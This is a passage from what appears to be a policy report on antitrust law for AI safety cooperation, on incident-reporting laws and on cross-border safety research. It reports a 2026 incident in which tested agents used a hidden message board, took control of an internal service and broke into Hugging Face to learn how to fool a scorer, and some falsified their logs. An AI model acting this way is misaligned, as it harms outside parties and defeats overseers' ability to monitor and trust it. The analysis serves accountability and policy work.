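A company that is unsure about a plan can ask the US government before it acts. The Justice Department replies with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, issues advisory opinions. Schnabel and Crane object that both often take months. This is too slow for a newly discovered jailbreak but acceptable for a permanent arrangement such as the FMF's agreement. The agencies can work faster, and in March 2020 they promised to answer within seven days about urgent plans to cooperate on the pandemic. But a favourable answer covers only the plan the company described and does not stop customers or state governments from suing.

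The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in time owes only actual damages, not triple damages, if it is found liable. To qualify, a body needs an open process with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. SAFA, the standards group planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would therefore have to give outsiders real influence. Its founders would still face their own legal risk, because the law does not protect the companies that take part.

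An older law gives similar protection to companies that notify the government of a joint research venture. Schnabel and Crane think it will rarely help in AI, because researchers who need to quickly discuss a new risk usually have no formal contract to report.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives much stronger protection to a narrower activity. It exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers had warned some companies against sharing information about cyber threats with competitors, and announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed the Act 20 months later.

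The 2015 Act probably covers a warning that hackers are trying to steal a model. It is much less likely to cover a report of a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons, and it doesn't cover a report that a model learned to cheat on its tests unless the cheating also created a cyber threat.

The Act is also temporary. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a few months. Roll Call reports that political objections helped delay a long-term renewal, and that the draft Great American AI Act would have extended the 2015 Act through fiscal year 2035. Congress has not passed that draft. A company's lawyers should check that the 2015 Act is in force on the day they intend to rely on it. Sharing done while it was in force remains protected.

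Companies also used to have general guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC, issued in 2000, which explained how the agencies judged collaborations between competitors and described "safety zones" in which they would normally not intervene. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024. According to aicentral, they asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 and closed the comment period in May, but had issued nothing when its article was published. Experts were still asking for guidance in November.

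New safety zones might not help the largest developers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, proposed one for research collaborations with a combined market share of up to 25%. If six frontier developers had equal shares, any two would together have 33% and fall outside it. Guidance describing permitted conduct, such as exchanging jailbreaks without discussing release dates, would help them more.

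### The Banks–Schiff bill

Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, which would create an exemption for AI. Two representatives, one from each party, introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate referred its version to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026).

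The bill covers the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be developed or used by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure with a significant impact on security or public health or safety
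- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI
- improve itself, or help other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these dangers
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The testers' jailbreak would probably qualify if it gave substantial help with cyber weapons. A model that hides its cheating from the software that monitors it could also qualify, because the bill mentions deceptive and evasive activity. This would remove some of the doubt about whether companies can safely discuss alignment failures. A model that flatters users or gives bad medical advice would usually fall outside the bill, although ordinary antitrust law may well allow companies to discuss those faults.

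Under the exemption, companies could exchange information or assistance on a covered risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI to reduce such a risk. Before a joint delay, they would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval.

Under the bill, a company that claims the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and exclusively to deal with a covered risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action serving another purpose. A company that receives information or help would have to use it only for AI security and have internal controls against other uses. People could still sue over conduct that the exemption does not cover. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a joint action by showing that the action would probably increase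 the covered AI risks overall.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as excluded. In the bill, these exclusions, and one for exchanging price or cost information, apply only to the part on sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. A price-fixing scheme would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but a boycott is harder to assess. If several companies agreed to refuse access to a suspected foreign copier, they might argue that they were limiting the use of AI and had given notice. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the exclusions to both parts and stating which joint refusals it wants to allow.

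The bill also sets no time limit on a joint delay and keeps the notice out of public records. Secrecy makes sense if the notice describes how to build a weapon, but it also means a small developer or a customer might not learn about a restriction in time to object. The Justice Department could publish a short statement naming the companies and the length of the delay without describing the risk in detail. An expiry date would make the companies justify any extension.

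### Whether the exemption is in the defence bill

The sponsors also tried to attach differently worded versions of the exemption to the annual defence bill. Representative Bob Latta proposed one in June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), and Schiff and Banks submitted another to the Senate on 13 July (Congressional Record, 2026).

| | Latta's amendment, June | Schiff–Banks amendment, 13 July | Separate bill, 23 July |
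|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a joint delay | To the Attorney General and the FTC | To the Attorney General | To the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Who can ask a court to stop it | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Who decides that companies acted in bad faith | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General | A court, with the burden of proof on the companies |

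The July bill protects companies more reliably, because officials can no longer end the exemption simply by deciding that the companies acted in bad faith. It also explicitly protects agreements to delay or limit AI, whereas the two amendments protected exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating such delays. The FTC has no role in the bill's notice procedure.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had "secured" a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. But the official record shows only that the Senate ordered the 13 July amendment "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote without adopting or rejecting it.

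By mid-October the defence bill had two main versions, one passed by the full House and one by the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). As of 17 November, Congress still had to agree on a final version (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), and negotiations were continuing on 1 December. Until lawmakers publish and pass that version, companies should assume they have no exemption for AI. The separate July bill is the latest complete proposal, but it is not law and faces the same January deadline as the whistleblower bills.

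### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety without being accused of collusion, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for an exemption for the company's talks with Anthropic and Google. The two positions may be closer than they seem, because those talks concerned a standards body, which companies can probably set up legally if they design it well. Amodei has also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development, which is much riskier. If OpenAI's talks moved from test methods to release dates, Lehane's view that they need no exemption would not protect the company in court.

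Whether the companies' request is narrow is also disputed. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means protecting a strong market position from challengers. PYMNTS also reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that a waiver could strengthen the largest firms.

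This fear of entrenching incumbents is reasonable, but it depends on which companies the agreement binds. Smaller rivals can catch up if only the leaders slow down, but an agreement that also binds those rivals protects the leaders. The leaders might also use a joint pause to save on research while keeping their customers. Their financial ties are another reason for suspicion. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, although both investors also sell their own AI products.

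The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has criticised the decision to withdraw the old guidelines under President Biden, saying it was "made entirely out of spite and resentment" and left businesses "in the dark". A regulator who fears that an exemption would help incumbents can still issue guidance on sharing vulnerabilities, because such guidance does not shut anyone out.

Schnabel and Crane argue that guidance would be a good start but not enough, because it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. They present the 2015 Act as a successful precedent for the Banks–Schiff bill. The Act is a good precedent for sharing information but a poor one for joint delays, because it dealt with cyber threats and did not let software companies agree to hold back new products. Schnabel and Crane disclose their own stake in the proposal. Their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, developed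 an earlier version and advised the sponsors.

Schnabel and Crane's best evidence that the law prevents useful work is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). He testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (training a model on another model's answers so that it acquires similar abilities), and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. But Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, and Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The six FMF members did manage to sign a sharing agreement under existing law.

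The bill is also difficult to apply to distillation, because a company that stops foreign competitors from copying its model may protect national security but also protects its own sales. If a court thought the commercial motive was more than an insubstantial part of the decision, the company would lose the exemption. Companies would be safer if they shared technical signs of copying, such as suspicious account patterns, and each decided alone which accounts to close.

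The experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption, and their most common answer was that guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited the Professional Engineers case and argued that competition agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. That expert preferred guidance to legislation because it is easier to correct as technology changes. But agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did in December 2024.

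The survey is limited because the Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or a count and asked only about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. An expert who opposed an exemption for those agreements might accept one for reporting vulnerabilities. Felstead is similarly selective, and looks for ways to allow joint testing and information sharing without giving up the core principles of competition law.

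The case for new legal protection is strongest for sharing information about vulnerabilities, because companies remain free to compete and the 2015 Act offers a model. Clear guidance could come first and would help cautious lawyers while Congress debates legislation. A joint slowdown needs more oversight than a notice that only the Justice Department sees, because the companies would choose what to hold back and for how long.

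One expert in the Chamber's survey wanted the government to set safety rules in advance instead of granting an exemption. Such rules would also solve a problem that Schnabel and Crane describe. A recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. A company that wanted to allow 90 days might fear losing customers to rivals that allowed only 30, and might break competition law if it persuaded those rivals to wait too. If Congress required 90 days from every frontier developer, no company would need an agreement with its competitors.

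## Disclosing a serious incident

A company that finds a flaw can usually take some time to decide which competitors to warn. After a serious incident, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, the company has to tell several groups quickly, and the law may set a deadline. Its first account will probably be incomplete because engineers will still be working out what happened.

### The order of work

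A developer that discovers a serious incident has seven things to do. Several can go on at once, but the order shows what to do first when there are too few people:

1. Contain the harm. Engineers stop the AI system, cut its connections and cancel any passwords it may have obtained.
2. Preserve the evidence. They copy the logs to a place the AI system can't reach before anyone rebuilds the damaged machines.
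3. Tell the people affected. Victims need to know what to check and how to protect themselves, even if nobody knows the cause yet.
4. Notify the authorities. A lawyer works out which laws apply, and the company files a short first report in time for the earliest deadline.
5. Warn peers. Other developers need enough detail to look for the same fault, under a label that restricts who else may see it.
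6. Publish an account of what happened, why, and what the company has changed.
7. Correct the account when new facts emerge, and date each correction.

Containing an incident can destroy evidence. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that its agents had compromised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuild also cleared an unauthorised message board the agents had been using. The company had kept a copy of the old storage, but it restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the people leading its response understood what the message board meant. A few days later, agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

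Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 7% of the agent transcripts they studied contained records that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Developers therefore need a second set of records that agents can't change.

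Responders should also prepare their tools in advance. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so the staff switched to a downloadable model on their own computers. This also avoided sending stolen passwords outside the company.

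### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Three laws require developers of frontier AI to report serious incidents to a government body. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU AI Act places a general duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can meet it.

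| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same events | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
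| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
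| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, but officials may share reports within government | Similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The law's clause on deception by models also excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

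The EU code has the most detailed timetable. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also check news reports and incident databases for cases they have missed, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

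The Hugging Face breach shows how much the triggers matter. As far as anyone has reported, it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it probably fell outside most of SB 53's definition. The deception clause might have applied, because the agents looked for ways to falsify their records. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer or greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits much better, if the code covers the models involved.

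China's rules require AI providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Under those rules, a provider might have no duty to report an agent that escaped from a test.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report safety incidents. The main proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The version introduced in July would also have barred states from adding their own incident-reporting duties.

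On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues note that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so companies could not yet compare its reporting triggers and deadlines with California's, and she was still reworking the bill on 1 December. In September, her co-author, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena. Like the whistleblower bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

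Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. It would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that has. Suppliers would have 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about anything that posed an acute national security risk (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees. Suppliers would also have to report known or suspected thefts, sabotage and unauthorised access, and recertify their information at least every 90 days.

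S. 5601 is not law. It was before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October and faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. Because it focuses on spies and theft, it might not cover an agent that broke into a civilian company during a test. The Pentagon would have to decide in its regulations whether such a break-in poses an acute national security risk. The House version of the annual defence bill would instead create a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department itself.

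A third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer to covering the July breach, though Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in June. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, and could add details later. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

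### Who knew what in the Hugging Face breach

The breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The table draws mainly on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
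|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting forbidden internet access. | That team, but not the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue. | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control of an internal service. It opens a security incident, reports a flaw to the software's maker and resumes testing. | OpenAI's responders and, in part, the software's maker |
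| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. | The public, but not whose models were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data. | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI, which starts to shut down the tests. | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
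| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link. | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible. | The public |

Hugging Face published its notice five days before OpenAI's admission. In it, the company said it did not yet know which AI model had attacked it and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It reported the attack to the police and told users to replace their access tokens (which work like passwords), so they could protect themselves without waiting for anyone to identify the attacker.

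The notice also helped to establish who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been cancelled. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and they understood it only when they compared what they had.

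OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, but that was 24 days after the alert of 27 June. A team had noticed the message board in May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

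A legal deadline would have made little difference if the reporting period had begun on 20 July. Assuming that each law applied and covered the incident, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the EU code's 25 July and California's 4 August, all after OpenAI's announcement. If the period had begun on 5 July, when OpenAI opened its first security incident, New York's deadline would have been 8 July and the EU's 10 July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The compromise of 5 July was inside OpenAI's systems and probably met none of the conditions for mandatory reporting. A duty to report it could have brought in outsiders in time to prevent the attack.

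### What the August reports added

OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its admission. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, published the 91-page joint investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

OpenAI's main contribution was to tell outsiders the internal history: the alert of 27 June, the decision to let the test continue, and the failure to pass the May observation to the people who handled the July incident. The company also examined the agents' training and found that rule-breaking of this kind had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Impossible tasks were another cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board.

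METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive, which was that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Other developers therefore cannot remove the incentive to cheat just by hiding a test's answers. The agents' effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

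The investigation was only partly independent. METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. They worked at OpenAI for six days, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators marked removals, including some details of how the research model was trained and used, and report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

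They could not run that model themselves. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though it had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. To check whether their data was complete, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind more than 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their agent counts are therefore fairly solid, but their descriptions of what individual agents were thinking are less certain.

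Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI told the agents to use only one specified method. Nobody independent has reviewed the decision of 27 June, because the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report and commented on the investigators' text, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check its claims.

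### Two other disclosures

Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at three companies on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the faulty tests dated back to April, so the public may have heard about some of them more than three months late. This delay does not show that Anthropic hid anything, because a company can only disclose what it has noticed. A public account should therefore say both when an incident happened and when the company discovered it.

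Anthropic said the tests had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. To avoid the same fault, other developers would also need to know who was supposed to check the connection and why they didn't.

OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A delay like this is worse for the people affected than a late public report. The operator of a government portal can check its own logs for signs of intrusion, but it may not know that it needs to. It may also have legal duties to citizens that it can't meet until it knows what happened. As soon as a developer has good reason to suspect that its system was involved, it should contact the operator, even if it needs several more weeks to finish its investigation.

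### What a useful public account contains

A useful account of an incident lets readers at another organisation work out whether the same thing could happen there. It needs to include a timeline, the causes, what remains uncertain, and the changes the company has made. Independent reviewers also need access to the evidence. In the invented case below, a developer's AI agent enters a supplier's server during a test and deletes 300 orders.

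| Element | Uninformative version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | "We acted quickly." | The agent deleted the orders on 3 March. An alert went to an unread mailbox on 4 March. An engineer found it on 9 March and called the supplier that day. |
| Causes | "There was a configuration error." | The test system contained a working password, and nobody was responsible for removing it. |
| Uncertainty | "We have no evidence of further harm." | The logs for 3 March are incomplete, so the agent may have read other records. |
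| Independent access | "Outside experts supported our review." | Two named reviewers saw all surviving logs and interviewed four engineers. The company removed customers' names but no findings. |
| Changes | "We have strengthened our safeguards." | The company removed all working passwords from test systems by 20 March. An engineer is now on call for alerts, and an outside firm will test both changes in June. |

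The timeline should include warnings that staff dismissed, because other companies may be dismissing similar ones. The account of the causes should cover people's decisions as well as software. OpenAI did both to some extent when it described the alert of 27 June, but it has not explained why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have had a reasonable rule that didn't suit the situation, and if so, other developers probably have the same one.

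A public account of an incident does not need to explain how to repeat the attack. Hugging Face's later technical report included lines of code, while OpenAI's was almost entirely text. Code helps security teams search their own systems, but a company can give it to them privately and publish the rest.

For serious cases, METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access they would need: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. The August investigators had interviews and many of the transcripts, but could not run the models or search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing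 a narrower one first.

Planned changes are easier to check if the company gives dates and names the person responsible. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a model's misbehaviour, who can stop a test and who tells the affected parties. These rules address the failures of May and June more directly than stopping the model does, but OpenAI was still developing them when it published the report.

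Corrections are a normal part of disclosing an incident. On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later it said this was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and added that the models had used accounts on four other services. The August report qualified OpenAI's July claim that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert of 19 July was about a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company made the link to Hugging Face the next day.

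Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revising a public account of an incident is a failure of reporting only if the company does it silently. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its original statement and left the old text below, so readers can see what the company believed at each stage. A company that fears criticism for every correction has a reason to wait until it is certain before publishing anything.

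### Whether reporting duties discourage voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) warned in May, two months before the breach, that badly designed reporting duties could make companies share less. Besides worrying that a remark in a sharing forum might trigger a legal duty, it gave three practical objections. Broad definitions produce so many reports that officials overlook the important ones. Vague definitions lead companies to report different things, so nobody can compare their reports. Short deadlines force companies to explain an incident's cause before they understand it.

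To illustrate the first objection, suppose developers have 12 serious incidents a year. A broad rule produces 1,200 reports that include all 12, so one report in 100 is serious. A narrow rule produces 40 reports that include eight of them, or one in five. Officials can read the 40 reports carefully, but they never hear about the other four incidents. Which rule is better depends on how well the authority can sort reports, which supports the FMF's point that governments must build the capacity to respond to reports as well as receive them.

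The FMF's objection to short deadlines is weaker because a first report doesn't have to explain the cause. Hugging Face wrote a useful notice within days without knowing who had attacked it. The EU code and Moran's bill let companies report the basic facts first and add the rest later. A law can also protect companies that make honest mistakes in a first report and correct them promptly.

Supporters of mandatory reporting reply that voluntary disclosure comes late or not at all. The July case supports this only in part. OpenAI disclosed quickly once it knew, but the victim had already announced the attack and called the police, so silence would have been risky. The earlier warning signs became public only in August, after the attack. If the agents had failed to break into Hugging Face, outsiders might never have heard of the message board.

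Other evidence suggests that voluntary arrangements were limited. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, whose latest entries date from October 2025, found no public information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had unpublished internal procedures, and OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Four companies gave METR non-public information for that report, which shows that some companies will disclose problems voluntarily when a trusted outsider asks.

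Much of the conflict depends on when the legal deadline starts to run. Suppose a developer has to report a serious breach within 72 hours of learning about it. If the 72 hours start when the company mentions the breach to other FMF members, it gains time by saying nothing to them. Starting the 72 hours when its own staff learn the facts would remove most of this incentive, which worries the FMF, because the company would have to report the breach by the same deadline whether or not it told other members.

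A regulator could still use a message to the exchange to prove that the company knew about the breach earlier than it claimed. To prevent this, legislators could give the exchange's records the same protection as near-miss reports, while leaving the company's own logs open to regulators. Near misses could stay in voluntary or confidential channels, as the FMF wants, but the law should define them narrowly. An agent that takes administrator control of a company's internal systems has already caused a security breach, even if it never reaches anyone else's systems.

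## Sharing safety knowledge across national borders

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out who was responsible for the July attack within a day of comparing their evidence. If the agents had broken into a company in Shanghai instead, OpenAI's lawyers would have asked whether export rules allowed OpenAI to send the technical details to China. The Chinese company might have had to consult its government before replying, and officials on both sides could have suspected espionage.

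### What changes at a border

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people work in the same office in California. Information that anyone can read is generally exempt, so publishing a finding can be legally simpler than telling one foreign colleague in private. This is awkward when a company wants to share a jailbreak with only a few people.

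Secrecy rules also limit what allies can share. Tests of whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon may draw on classified knowledge, so a government institute may be unable to show a foreign partner the questions. Researchers who can't get visas in time miss the meetings where people build trust, and organisers may have to hold those meetings in a third country that everyone can enter.

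Translation can hide disagreements about what safety means. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes some Chinese industry commitments as "safety-focused", but their title is translated in its reference list as "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment". Seventeen companies signed the document, which came from a think tank under China's industry ministry.

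Chinese regulators long concentrated on social and political control, so a Chinese official who hears "AI safety" may think first of forbidden content. The gap between Chinese and Western usage has narrowed. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published an updated safety framework that also covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves beyond human control. Western governments have changed their vocabulary too. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name a few months later.

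Governments also fear helping a rival. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. An official who believes this may see joint safety research as another way for China to gain access to American AI.

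Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author.

### Which research rivals could do together

Universities already ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to consider whether their results could be misused. Bucknall and colleagues object that such checks rarely consider what is particular to a technology. They propose asking four questions about any joint project on AI safety:

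1. Could it make the most capable AI systems more capable, wherever they are?
2. Could it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
3. Could it expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
4. Could it give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software?

They then apply these questions to four areas of research. The table summarises their reasoning.

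| | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI generally | Mostly unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, because general tools have many uses | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a new test |
| Helps the rival in particular | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Minimal | Possible, but shared systems make progress easier to see | Possible if testers share ways to get the best performance from a model |
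| Exposes secrets | Possible, especially in inspections of hardware | Avoidable | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | High for cyberattacks, low for bias |
| Allows harm | A partner could build in a way to cheat | No direct route, but states may bend standards to suit themselves | Misuse of computing power, or tampering | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Each government therefore knew in advance how much the others could see. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and mostly record what both sides already know.

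Infrastructure includes shared testing software and computing clusters. A cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations carry a less obvious risk. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers first have to get its best performance, and the techniques they use for this can also improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built this instruction into their products.

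Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. This is a useful default, but individual projects can differ a lot from the rest of their area. For example, an inspector verifying activity in a data centre could learn far more than a researcher who helps write evaluation questions about biased answers. The paper also does not try to compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. Methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage, so working on them together is fairly safe but won't give anyone warning of a faulty model this year.

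The authors reason from the nature of each kind of work and do not measure what information leaked from past projects. Two of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists and so has an interest in finding areas where the two sides can cooperate.

### What the United States told its nuclear rivals

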